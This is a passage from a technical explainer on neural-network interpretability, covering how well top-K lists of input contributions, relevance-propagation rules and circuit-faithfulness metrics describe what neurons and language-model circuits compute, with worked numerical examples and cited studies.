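In the example with sizes 1/i, if the signs are random, ten draws with these probabilities have a typical error of 2.3, compared with 0.31 for the sum of the ten largest terms. Sampling would need about 580 draws to match that accuracy. Drawing all terms with equal probability raises the typical error of ten draws to 12.8. If every contribution is positive, however, the top-ten sum is 4.56 too low, because top-K sums are accurate only when the dropped terms largely cancel. Size-based sampling has no error in this case, since it is accurate when there is little cancellation in the whole sum.

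The perfect result for positive terms requires already knowing the net sum, because the probabilities depend on G, which in that case is the net sum. More generally, anyone who has computed the size of every contribution can add the contributions up with their signs. Sampling saves work in matrix multiplication because the best probabilities depend only on the lengths of the columns and rows, which take much less computation than the full product. (The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares.) Drineas and colleagues prove that, with these probabilities, the expected error is at most ‖A‖‖B‖/√s, where ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are the lengths of the two matrices when each is treated as one long list. Halving this limit takes four times as many draws. For a neuron, the limit is the length of the weight vector times the length of the input vector, divided by √s, and this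 can be much larger than the net sum.

One can also keep the largest terms exactly and sample only the rest. *Winner-Take-All Column Row Sampling for Memory Efficient Adaptation of Language Model* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this to save memory when fine-tuning language models. It proves that the combination has lower variance than sampling alone if the exact terms' share of the probability is greater than their share of the budget. With a budget of ten in the 1/i example, two exact terms just meet this condition, since they have 20.04 per cent of the probability and use 20 per cent of the budget. Keeping them exactly lowers the typical error only from 2.3 to 2.1, because most of the gross sum is in the terms left to sample. *Matrix Product Sketching via Coordinated Sampling* (2025) describes a newer variant, threshold sampling, in which each row of a matrix is included or left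 out independently of the others. This makes the variance easier to analyse.

Adelman and Silberstein found that when the entries of at least one matrix are independent and average zero, the terms are unbiased without reweighting, and reweighting only increases the error. Even an unbiased pre-activation estimate can produce a biased output. If the true pre-activation is zero and the estimate is +1 or −1 equally often, the true ReLU output is zero but the estimated output averages 0.5. Liu, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the network's activations exactly and sampling only when calculating the weight updates.

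Sampling is also awkward as an explanation because repeating it on the same neuron and input gives a different list. With size-based probabilities, every drawn term adds the same magnitude to the estimate, so a reader can't tell from one draw which contributions were large. A better explanation lists the largest terms exactly and uses sampling only to estimate the total of the rest.

### One list for a whole layer

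Ranking by size is also used to make trained language models run faster. The neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, so a computer can skip an input entirely only if it can be dropped for all of them. *WINA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore chooses one set of inputs for a whole layer. The method is designed for speed, but its error theorem also helps show when ranking by size is justified.

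A layer's weight matrix W has a row for each neuron and a column for each input. WINA gives input i the score |xᵢ| × ‖Wᵢ‖, where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of column i. It keeps the K inputs with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Earlier methods such as TEAL rank inputs by |xᵢ| alone. If the layer has only one neuron, WINA's score is |wᵢxᵢ|, so it ranks contributions by absolute value. WINA's score is also proportional to the best sampling probability that Drineas and colleagues derived.

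A shared list can omit an input that matters to one neuron. Suppose one input has a weight of 3 into a single neuron and zero into 99 others, while another has a weight of 0.5 into all 100. Their column lengths are 3 and 5, so if both inputs have the same value, WINA ranks the second higher, although it contributes only a sixth as much to that single neuron.

Chen and colleagues measure the error by squaring each neuron's remainder and adding up the squares:

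error² = Σ xᵢ²‖Wᵢ‖² + Σ xᵢxⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ),

where the sums again cover the dropped inputs and all pairs of different dropped inputs. The theorem requires the columns of W to be orthogonal, meaning that Wᵢ · Wⱼ, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is zero for every pair. The second sum then disappears, and dropping the inputs with the lowest scores gives the smallest possible error. Random signs removed the same kind of sum for a single neuron, but only on average. With orthogonal columns, it is zero for every input.

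However, a single neuron almost never meets this condition. Each of its columns is just one weight, so two columns are orthogonal only if at least one of the weights is zero. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the top-K sum of any neuron with two or more nonzero weights.

To make the columns orthogonal, Chen and colleagues rotate the inputs, which replaces them with mixtures of the originals. They then adjust the rest of the model so that its output stays the same. Their algorithm takes each rotation from one weight matrix and also applies it to others that receive the same inputs, so it guarantees orthogonal columns only in the matrix that supplied the rotation. Rotating the inputs also makes the terms harder to interpret. For a single neuron, it would produce one mixture that contributes the entire net sum. Listing only that term would leave no remainder, but it wouldn't show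 which original inputs mattered.

The guarantee is weaker for networks with several layers. It holds only without nonlinearities, and even then WINA minimises an upper limit on the error, not necessarily the error itself. One step of the proof also needs the product of successive weight matrices to have orthogonal columns, which the stated condition doesn't ensure.

WINA still performs better than TEAL in most of the tests. On single random layers with orthogonal columns, dropping half the inputs gave an average error of 2.70 with WINA and 4.86 when ranking by |xᵢ| alone. With 65 per cent of inputs set to zero, Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on eight commonsense tests fell from 69.7 per cent to 65.1 per cent with WINA and 61.1 per cent with TEAL. TEAL reached 63.1 per cent when given the same rotated inputs as WINA, so about half of WINA's advantage came from the rotation and half from the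 ranking. The loss of accuracy also depended heavily on the task. With WINA at the same setting, Llama-3-8B fell from 73.0 to 65.6 per cent on the commonsense tests, but from 50.0 to 5.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of multi-step maths word problems.

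## What happens when contributions cancel?

An error of 0.5 is only 1% of a net sum of 50, but it is a seventh of the ten-input neuron's net sum. Contributions with opposite signs shrink the net sum without shrinking any single term. A neuron with a lot of cancellation therefore needs a longer list to guarantee the same relative accuracy.

### The cancellation ratio

The cancellation ratio κ is the gross sum G divided by the absolute value of the net sum N:

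κ = G / |N|

The ratio of the gross sum to the absolute value of the net sum is 1 when all contributions share a sign. For the ten-input neuron it is 15.3 / 3.5, or about 4.4. The ratio rises quickly as the positive and negative totals get closer in size. If the smaller side holds 25 per cent of the gross sum, the ratio is 2. At 45 per cent it is 10, and at 49.5 per cent it is 100.

Dividing the worst-case error, (1 − m)G for a captured mass of m, by |N| gives a limit on the relative error:

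|remainder| / |N| ≤ κ(1 − m)

If nothing cancels, a list has to capture 90 per cent of the gross sum to guarantee a relative error of at most 10 per cent. That share rises to 97.7 per cent if the ratio of the gross sum to the net sum is 4.4, and to 99.9 per cent if the ratio is 100.

Chance alone can produce a gross-to-net ratio of 100. If a neuron has 10,000 contributions of equal size and random sign, its gross sum is 10,000 times the size of one term, while its net sum is typically about 100 times that size. Dropping 1,000 terms then causes a typical error of 32 per cent of a typical net sum. That is far below the 1,000 per cent that the bound allows, but about three times the 10 per cent error that the same cut would cause if all the terms shared a sign.

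Numerical analysts call this ratio the condition number of a sum and use it to judge how badly rounding errors can distort the total. Accurate Algorithms' *Accurate summation*, a guide for programmers, links such badly conditioned sums to chapter 4 of a 2002 textbook by Nicholas Higham. In later work, Blanchard, Higham and Mary, in *A Class of Fast and Accurate Summation Algorithms* (2020), split the relative error of any computed sum into two factors. In the terms used here,

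|remainder| / |N| = κ × |remainder| / G.

The last fraction is the backward error, the smallest percentage change to the individual terms that would make the wrong total correct. For the three largest terms of the ten-input neuron, the remainder is 0.5 and the backward error is 3.3 per cent. If every positive contribution were 3.3 per cent smaller and every negative one 3.3 per cent larger in magnitude, the full sum would equal the top-three sum of 3.0. Multiplying the backward error by the cancellation ratio gives a relative error of 14 per cent.

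Rounding causes much less error than dropping terms. *QRecoupling.jl* (2026), a paper on software for sums in quantum physics, gives the typical relative error of ordinary double-precision addition as κ times 2⁻⁵³, or about κ parts in 10¹⁶. Only an enormous κ would ruin such a sum, but dropping a term changes that term by 100 per cent, so even a κ of 4 can matter.

The ratio is undefined when the net sum is exactly zero, as *Parallel Algorithms for Summing Floating-Point Numbers* (2016) points out. The backward error is still defined, because it divides by the gross sum. The bias can also increase the relative error. In the ten-input neuron, the bias of −2.0 cancels more than half of the net sum, so an error of 0.5 is 14 per cent of the net sum but a third of the pre-activation.

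A high ratio can come from a large value that the inputs share. Suppose two inputs have values of 10.2 and 10.0 and weights of +1 and −1. Their contributions are +10.2 and −10.0, so the ratio is 101. If both inputs usually have values near 10, we can use 10 as the baseline for each. The contributions then become +0.2 and 0, which still sum to 0.2, but the ratio falls to 1. It is therefore worth trying another baseline before concluding that a high ratio reflects strong opposing evidence.

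### Adding the terms one at a time

The table adds the ten contributions in order of absolute value. The error is at most κ(1 − m). The last column gives the ReLU output after adding the bias to the shortened sum.

| K | Term added | Top-K sum | Captured mass | Relative error | Limit on the error | ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.0 | 5.0 | 33% | 43% | 294% | 3.0 |
| 2 | −4.0 | 1.0 | 59% | 71% | 180% | 0 |
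| 3 | +2.0 | 3.0 | 72% | 14% | 123% | 1.0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 82% | 57% | 80% | 0 |
| 5 | +0.8 | 2.3 | 87% | 34% | 57% | 0.3 |
| 6 | +0.6 | 2.9 | 91% | 17% | 40% | 0.9 |
| 7 | +0.5 | 3.4 | 94% | 3% | 26% | 1.4 |
| 8 | −0.4 | 3.0 | 97% | 14% | 14% | 1.0 |
| 9 | +0.3 | 3.3 | 99% | 6% | 6% | 1.3 |
| 10 | +0.2 | 3.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.5 |

The full neuron fires, with an output of 1.5. But with only two or four terms, the sum is too small to overcome the bias, so the ReLU output is zero. The four-term list therefore gives the wrong result for whether the neuron fires, even though it captures 82 per cent of the gross sum.

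A list is certain to get the sign of the pre-activation right once the gross sum of the dropped terms is smaller than the size of the pre-activation. For this neuron that happens at K = 6, where the dropped terms have a gross sum of 1.4 and the pre-activation is 1.5.

The error rises on three occasions as the list grows. A new term reduces the error only if it has the same sign as the current remainder and is less than twice its size. At K = 1 the remainder is −1.5. The next term, −4.0, has the same sign but overshoots, leaving a remainder of +2.5. At K = 3 the remainder is +0.5 and the next term is −1.5, which increases the error because it has the opposite sign. The same happens at K = 7, where the remainder is +0.1 and the next term is −0.4.

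This makes it risky to choose K by looking for a small error. Three terms give a better estimate than four, five or six, so someone who checked only K = 3 might conclude that three inputs explain the neuron. The estimate is close because the seven dropped terms happen to mostly cancel, with the positive ones adding up to +2.4 and the negative ones to −1.9. If they all had the same sign, the three-term estimate would be off by 4.3, more than the neuron's actual net sum. Adding a term always lowers the limit on the error, but it can raise the error itself.

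### The right total from the wrong terms

As the pair +5.0 and −1.5 showed, terms chosen only to match the net sum can leave out one of the largest contributions. That pair is one of several sets that add up to exactly 3.5, and each suggests a different explanation:

| Terms kept | Captured mass | What the list suggests |
|---|---|---|
| +5.0, −1.5 | 42% | one strong supporting input and a weak opposing one |
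| +2.0, +0.8, +0.5, +0.2 | 23% | several modest supporting inputs and no opposition |
| +5.0, −4.0, +2.0, +0.5 | 75% | two strong inputs that nearly cancel, with some help from others |

We couldn't choose between the three sets by their totals alone. Only the last set includes the −4.0 from the second input. Setting that input to zero would raise the pre-activation from 1.5 to 5.5, a larger change than zeroing any other input except the first. Someone who relied on either of the other sets would expect no change.

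Terms that match the net sum exactly on one input also may not match it on another. Suppose that on a second input the −4.0 becomes −2.0 and everything else stays the same, so the net sum rises to 5.5. The pair +5.0 and −1.5 still gives 3.5, so its error goes from zero to 2.0. The two largest terms, now +5.0 and −2.0, give 3.0, so their error is 2.5, as it was on the first input. A constant correction would therefore remove the error of the two largest terms on both inputs, but no constant would do so for the pair that matched by coincidence.

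### Keeping the signs apart

A simple remedy is to report the positive and negative terms separately. Of the ten-input neuron's four largest terms, the two positive ones, +5.0 and +2.0, make up 7.0 of the 9.4 on the positive side. The two negative ones, −4.0 and −1.5, make up 5.5 of the 5.9 on the negative side. Nothing cancels within a side, so these shares can only rise as the list gets longer. From the same four terms, the reader can now tell that the list leaves out 2.4 on the positive side and only 0.4 on the negative side, which is why its sum is 2.0 too low.

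This gets harder when the scores must describe the neuron's output, because a ReLU's output depends only on the total it receives. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, has two rules for this step. Its Rescale rule multiplies every contribution by the same factor, which is the output's change from the baseline divided by the pre-activation's change from the baseline.

Suppose a neuron has no bias and a baseline of zero, and its positive contributions total +3 and its negative ones −4. Its pre-activation is −1, so its output is zero, the same as at the baseline. Because the output hasn't changed, Rescale gives every input a score of zero. A reader couldn't tell from these scores whether the neuron had received any input.

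The RevealCancel rule measures what each side does both with and without the other:

1. Starting from the baseline, adding the positive side alone raises the output from 0 to 3. If the negative side is already present, adding the positive side takes the pre-activation from −4 to −1 and the output stays at 0. The average effect is +1.5.
2. Adding the negative side alone leaves the output at 0. If the positive side is already present, adding the negative side lowers the output from 3 to 0. The average effect is −1.5.

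The scores still add up to zero, but they now show that the neuron would have fired without the opposing inputs. Each side's score is its Shapley value, which in game theory is a player's average effect over every order in which the players could join.

Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a small network that computes the smaller of two numbers as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). With inputs of 5 and 3, the output is 5 − 2 = 3. Rescale assigns 0 to the first input and 3 to the second, because the first input's direct contribution of +5 cancels its contribution of −5 through the ReLU. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients also give all the credit to one input. RevealCancel assigns 1.5 to each input, which makes more sense, since the output depends on comparing them.

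They also tested the rules on trained networks. On simulated DNA sequences, one of the network's tasks was to recognise when two short patterns were both present. Rescale, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input sometimes missed one of the patterns, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. On handwritten digits, they used the scores to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, whose removal should turn one digit into another. RevealCancel chose better pixels than the other methods they compared, and replacing it with Rescale made the results worse.

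The RevealCancel rule can give credit to noise. If a neuron stays off because its inputs contain nothing of interest, the sensible score for all of them is zero. RevealCancel may still report support and opposition, because it measures the effect each side would have had alone. For this reason, the cleanest results on DNA came from using Rescale in the early convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in later layers. RevealCancel also multiplies all the terms on one side by the same factor, so it doesn't show which opposing input cancelled which supporting one.

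Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method of Bach and colleagues, separates the signs differently. In its basic rule, a neuron with a score R to pass back gives input i the share cᵢ/N. These shares become huge when N is close to zero, and their absolute values add up to κ, so the cancellation ratio directly sets the size of the scores. One fix adds a small constant ε to the denominator, as Sarpong and Commey describe, but the scores then no longer add up exactly to R. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that the alpha-beta rule was another response to this instability. In the form that *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) uses, it is

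Rᵢ = α × (cᵢ / P) × R for a positive contribution, and

Rᵢ = −β × (cᵢ / Q) × R for a negative one,

where P and Q are the totals of the positive and negative contributions. The positive inputs share αR between them and the negative inputs share −βR. Setting α − β = 1 makes the total come to R. Some papers reverse the sign of β and write the condition as α + β = 1.

For the ten-input neuron, with an output of 1.5 to distribute and nothing assigned to the bias, the rules give these scores:

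| Rule | Score for +5.0 | Score for −4.0 | All positive scores | All negative scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, or the basic relevance rule | +2.14 | −1.71 | +4.03 | −2.53 |
| RevealCancel | +2.37 | −2.00 | +4.45 | −2.95 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | +1.60 | −1.02 | +3.00 | −1.50 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | +0.80 | 0 | +1.50 | 0 |

According to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), setting α = 2 and β = 1 works well for many networks, produces sharp heatmaps and shows evidence against a prediction as negative scores. But these settings also fix the cancellation ratio of the scores at 3 for every neuron with contributions of both signs, whatever the ratio of its actual contributions.

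This can change which inputs belong on a top-K list. Suppose a neuron has ten contributions of +1 and one of −0.5, and R equals the net sum of 9.5. The positive inputs share 2R = 19, so each gets 1.9. The negative input gets −9.5, the largest score in magnitude, even though its contribution is the smallest. If there were no negative contributions, no input would receive the negative share, and the scores would add up to 2R unless the software handled this case separately.

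*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports that the rule was quite unstable when inputs or weights contained zeros, except when β was set to zero. Zeros were common in that work because it used L1 regularisation and one-hot encoded categories. They probably cause instability because they leave some neurons with little or nothing to sum on either the positive or the negative side, so the formula still divides by a number near zero.

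Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the opposing inputs, which avoids this problem on the negative side. That may suit someone who wants only the evidence for a predicted class, but it can mislead when the output is a quantity that rises and falls. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tried this setting in one layer of a network that predicts the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables. Compared with scores from the ε rule, the resulting scores overstated the importance of regions where the predicted variables tended to increase.

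### Cancellation created by adding up scores

Researchers can also create cancellation within a single input's scores by adding them up over many token positions or examples before ranking the inputs. If an input scores +6.0 at one token and −5.8 at another, its total is +0.2, so it ranks below an input that scores +0.5 at one token and zero elsewhere. The effects of one neuron along different paths can cancel in much the same way.

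In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how often cancellation changes the ranking of connections in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They used sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something. They scored each connection with edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if the connection carried its value from a different input. They then ranked the connections in two ways. The first ranking added the absolute values of the scores over all positions and examples. The second added the signed scores over the positions in each example, then added the absolute values of those sums over examples.

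The two rankings are identical unless scores cancel between positions. As a control, Haklay and colleagues also measured how much one method's ranking changed across different subsets of the data.

| Connections compared | Difference due to cancellation | Control | Rank correlation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 0.760 | 0.985 |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 0.831 | 0.991 |
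| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 0.877 | 0.992 |

Adding up signed scores would replace about one in six of the connections in the top 1 per cent. The effect was largest at the very top of the ranking, the part that matters most for a short list.

Taking absolute values before summing prevents cancellation, but it favours connections with small scores at many positions over those with a large score at one. When Haklay and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with one based on each connection's largest score in an example, the top 1 per cent differed by 17.5 per cent, against 3.6 per cent in the control. They therefore score each position separately, and on a task about dates they could match the faithfulness of ordinary circuits with far fewer connections. For texts of different lengths, their method still adds signed scores within spans of several tokens and averages them over examples, so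 some cancellation can remain.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found less cancellation in a simpler task. Five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D … A B C. When Makou and colleagues added each connection's signed scores over positions, between 87 and 93 per cent of the total absolute score remained, which corresponds to an overall cancellation ratio of only about 1.08 to 1.15.

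The task left little room for cancellation above 7 to 13 per cent. The first 17 positions all had scores of zero, because the two versions of the text that the method compares were identical there. The position where the model makes its prediction accounted for 64 to 74 per cent of the total size of the remaining scores. The 7 to 13 per cent is also a total over all connections, so cancellation may be much higher for individual connections. It isn't directly comparable with Haklay and colleagues' 17.1 per cent, which counts changes in a ranking.

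Even this modest cancellation limited what Makou and colleagues could conclude. They wanted to know whether circuits for common and rare tokens used different connections or the same connections at different positions. Because signed scores can cancel, they couldn't determine how much of the difference between the circuits came from each cause.

Averaging over examples can hide even more. A contribution that is +3 on half of the examples and −3 on the rest averages zero, even if it is the largest term on every example. This happens especially easily by accident with matched sentences. If "The parent" is the baseline for "The parents", swapping the two reverses the sign of every contribution. A dataset that contains each pair in both orders therefore gives every contribution an average of exactly zero, including those that distinguish singular from plural. Averaging absolute values would keep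 these contributions on the list but discard their signs, so the list would have to give the signs for singular and plural separately.

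## How is faithfulness measured?

Some measures of faithfulness compare the shortened sum with the full one. Others keep only the listed components in the network, or remove them, and measure how the network's output changes. For a single neuron, comparing the sums is often enough and takes only arithmetic. When the list covers components in several layers, there is no single sum to compare, so changing the network is necessary.

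### Comparing the sums

Coverage is the top-K sum divided by the net sum. Relative error is the distance between coverage and 100 per cent, so coverages of 143 and 57 per cent both give a relative error of 43 per cent. Coverage is more informative because it shows whether the top-K sum is too high or too low.

Captured mass, the share of the gross sum that the list includes, can rise while coverage falls. When the ten-input neuron's list grows from three terms to four, captured mass rises from 72 to 82 per cent but coverage falls from 86 to 43 per cent, so which list ranks as better depends on the measure used.

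Both measures describe a single example. Over a dataset, we can compute the correlation between the top-K sums and the net sums, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. A constant error doesn't lower it. Suppose that x₂ contributes −4, −3, −2 and −1 on four examples while the neuron's other contributions stay the same, and that the list always consists of x₁ and x₂. The top-K sums are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the net sums are 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. The correlation is 1, although every top-K sum is 2.5 too low.

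Explained variance, often written R², does count this error:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the net sum)

R² is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for always guessing the average net sum. Here the mean squared error is 6.25 and the variance is 1.25, so R² is −4. Some versions of the formula subtract the average error first, which would give this list an R² of 1.

A list containing only x₂ would also correlate perfectly with the net sum, even though it omits the +5.0 that x₁ contributes on every example. The omission is acceptable if the reader wants to know why the neuron responds more strongly to one example than to another, but misleading if they want to know what makes it fire at all.

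### Keeping or removing the listed parts

A sufficiency test keeps the listed components and switches off the rest, and a comprehensiveness test does the reverse. If the list is good, the output should remain in the first test and disappear in the second.

The example neuron's two largest contributions fail both tests. Their sum is too small to overcome the bias, so the neuron doesn't fire on them alone. When only those two inputs are set to zero, the pre-activation is 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5, so the neuron fires.

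Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, ran both tests on three small language models, ranking the neurons in the MLP layers. For the sufficiency test, they kept only the top-ranked neuron and set all the other MLP neurons to zero. The model OPT-125m still made the same prediction on 88.80 per cent of examples from MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. When they kept a random neuron instead, it made the same prediction on 88.77 per cent. Yu and colleagues attribute the high scores to the attention layers, which move information between tokens and which the test left intact.

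Removing neurons separated good lists from random ones better, at least on some tasks. Setting the top 100 neurons to zero left 67.8 per cent of OPT-125m's predictions unchanged on a fact-checking dataset, compared with 99.9 per cent for 100 random neurons. But on commonsense questions, removing the top 100 changed essentially no predictions.

A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the network scores when the list contributes nothing. If we use the random neuron as that baseline, the top neuron achieves only (88.80 − 88.77) / (100 − 88.77), or 0.3 per cent, of the possible improvement on MNLI.

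### Circuits and normalised scores

The same tests apply to circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the network's computation graph. A node can be a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron, and an edge is a connection through which one node affects another. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, meaning they replace the values there with others that should carry no relevant information.

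They also need a number, m, that measures the behaviour. In language models this is often a logit difference. A logit is the score that the model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. For "The parents", m could be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Normalised faithfulness is then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m(N) is the result for the full network, m(C) the result with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) the result with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the full network scores 1, and one that does no better than the fully ablated network scores 0.

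Circuit completeness, as Arora and colleagues define it, ablates the circuit and keeps the rest:

completeness = (m(N∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N∖C is the network without the circuit. Despite the name, the best score is 0, because the rest of the network should then be unable to produce the behaviour.

If m is one neuron's pre-activation and ablation sets inputs to zero, the bias cancels and faithfulness equals coverage. Completeness equals the remainder divided by the net sum, so the two scores always add up to 1 and the second provides no new information. This changes once the neuron's ReLU is included:

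| K | Coverage | Captured mass | Faithfulness of the ReLU output | Completeness of the ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143% | 33% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | 59% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 86% | 72% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 43% | 82% | 0 | 0 |

With four terms, completeness is perfect because the neuron can't fire without these inputs, but faithfulness is zero because these inputs alone can't make it fire.

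The reverse can happen when a network has a backup. Suppose its output is the larger of two signals, both equal to 1. A circuit with only one of the signals has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst result, because the other signal produces the same output when the circuit is removed. Measuring only faithfulness would not reveal the backup.

### What replaces an ablated component

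Researchers mainly use three kinds of replacement value:

- **Zero ablation** sets the component to zero.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average over a dataset.
- **Counterfactual ablation**, also called resample ablation, gives it the value it has on another input, usually one with a different correct answer.

For a single neuron, choosing a replacement value is the same as choosing a baseline, and the choice can change whether a list counts as faithful. If the counterfactual is the second input from earlier, on which x₂ contributes −2.0 instead of −4.0 and nothing else changes, a list containing only x₂ has a faithfulness of 1 and a list containing only x₁ has a faithfulness of 0. With zero ablation, the same lists score −1.14 and 1.43.

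Zero ablation is simple, but it can produce activations unlike any the network normally has. Mean and counterfactual ablation usually stay closer to normal activity. They remove only the information that varies across the dataset and keep what all the examples share. This helps isolate how a model predicts "is" rather than "are", but it won't reveal how the model predicts that a verb comes next.

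Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed how much such choices matter in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They compared seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two used the same combination of ablation settings. They also retested a well-known GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

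This score was higher when Miller and colleagues ablated individual edges instead of whole nodes, and the median for edges was well above 100 per cent when the test used the token positions specified for the circuit. Counterfactual ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating every token position also lowered the score, and some combinations of settings put it below zero. Even with mean ablation alone, the score rose steadily as they used more examples to compute the mean.

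A small compiled model shows why no single setting is correct. Researchers can translate a short program directly into a transformer's weights, so they know exactly how the model works. One such model calculates the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its edges supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every text. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under counterfactual ablation, which leaves it unchanged.

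Three automatic search methods had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit in models of this kind. However, the searches used or approximated counterfactual ablation, while the supposedly correct circuit assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both and had all three methods score edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly. The choice of ablation is therefore part of the definition of the task.

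### One score for many circuit sizes

A faithfulness score also depends on the circuit's size. To compare methods for finding circuits, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's edges to all of them, and plot it against the share of edges kept, k. They calculate two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, both from k = 0 to k = 1.

Here f(Cₖ) is the faithfulness of the circuit of size k. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f(Cₖ) against k, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. Earlier work had used "faithfulness" both for finding components that improve performance, which CPR suits, and for finding all components that affect performance, which CMD suits.

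A faithfulness score above 1 means that the circuit produces the behaviour more strongly than the full network does, because it omits components that push the other way. This doesn't make the circuit a better description of the network. We can see this by plotting the example neuron's coverage against the share of its terms kept, starting from zero. Ranking by signed value gives a CPR of 2.11 and a CMD of 1.21. Ranking by absolute value gives 0.78 and 0.31, which is worse on CPR but much better on CMD.

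The scores of trained networks can look even further apart. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of only 0.04 for one edge-scoring method on the IOI task in Gemma-2, a Google language model. These numbers can't describe the same circuits, because CPR can never differ from 1 by more than CMD. The same edge scores can still lead to both results, since ranking them by absolute value selects different edges than ranking them by signed value.

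Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. Mueller and colleagues join the measured points with straight lines, which gives the circuit with half of the edges 40 per cent of the total weight, while all the circuits with 1 per cent of the edges or fewer together get about 1.4 per cent. If circuits recovered nothing at any size short of the full network, the CMD would be 0.75, which is what random circuits scored for GPT-2 on the IOI task. The individual points on the curve are therefore more informative about short lists than either area.

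The benchmark also provides newer evidence about how the choice of ablation affects circuit search. Mueller and colleagues searched for circuits with edge attribution patching, using different replacement values, but always evaluated the circuits with counterfactual ablation. For GPT-2 on the IOI task, CMD was 0.03 when the search also used counterfactual values, 0.29 when it used means, and 0.30 when it used "optimal" values, which are constants trained to disrupt the model as little as possible. Counterfactual values gave better results than means in all eleven combinations of model and task.

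Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the search then resembles the test more closely. For a more independent check, they used a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit and scored how well each ranking put the true edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Rankings based on means scored 0.78, and those based on counterfactual values scored 0.73. The difference is small and was measured on one model, but it suggests that part of the counterfactual advantage comes from matching the test.

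### Why some inputs get extreme scores

Miller and colleagues measured faithfulness scores in the tens of thousands of per cent for some individual prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the cause of such extreme scores in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, using three tasks: subject-verb agreement, IOI, and completing a range of years with a later year. Their main measure is unfaithfulness, |1 − faithfulness|, with everything outside the circuit set to counterfactual values.

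One possible cause of this variation was that researchers usually average edge scores over many examples, which might produce a circuit that suits some examples better than others. Wu and colleagues therefore found a separate circuit for each example, but unfaithfulness still varied greatly. In one group of agreement sentences, with a target of 826 edges per circuit in GPT-2 small, most examples had low unfaithfulness, but one scored about 20. That example had scored 0.267 with only 31 edges, and it reached about 80 with some larger circuits.

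The extreme scores came mainly from dividing by a small number. The faithfulness formula divides by the full model's effect, which is the change in m between the counterfactual and the original input, and this effect was usually close to zero where the scores were extreme. When Wu and colleagues measured the gap between circuit and model without dividing, the gap tended to be larger for examples with larger effects.

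Circuits of the same size had larger relative errors on examples with small effects. Wu and colleagues explain this by the share of score mass captured, which is the total absolute score of the circuit's edges divided by that of all edges. This is captured mass applied to a whole network. On examples with small effects, the scores were spread over more edges, so a circuit of a given size captured less of the total. The paper calls the underlying pattern selective contribution scaling. As the effect gets larger, the scores of the most important edges grow a lot, while the many small scores hardly change.

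An invented example shows the effect on relative error. Suppose ten main terms contribute +1.0 each on a strong example and +0.1 each on a weak one. Another thousand terms each have magnitude 0.01 and add up to +0.5 on both examples. The list keeps the ten main terms.

| | Net sum | Captured mass | Error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong example | 10.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Weak example | 1.5 | 9% | 0.5 | 33% |

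The evidence for this explanation is a set of rank correlations. They mostly have the same sign across sentence templates and circuit sizes, with some exceptions in the task about years, but many are not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between examples is largely benign. That seems right as an explanation of why the numbers get so large. But a small gap can still matter when the effect is small, because a gap larger than the effect can make the circuit push the output in the wrong direction.

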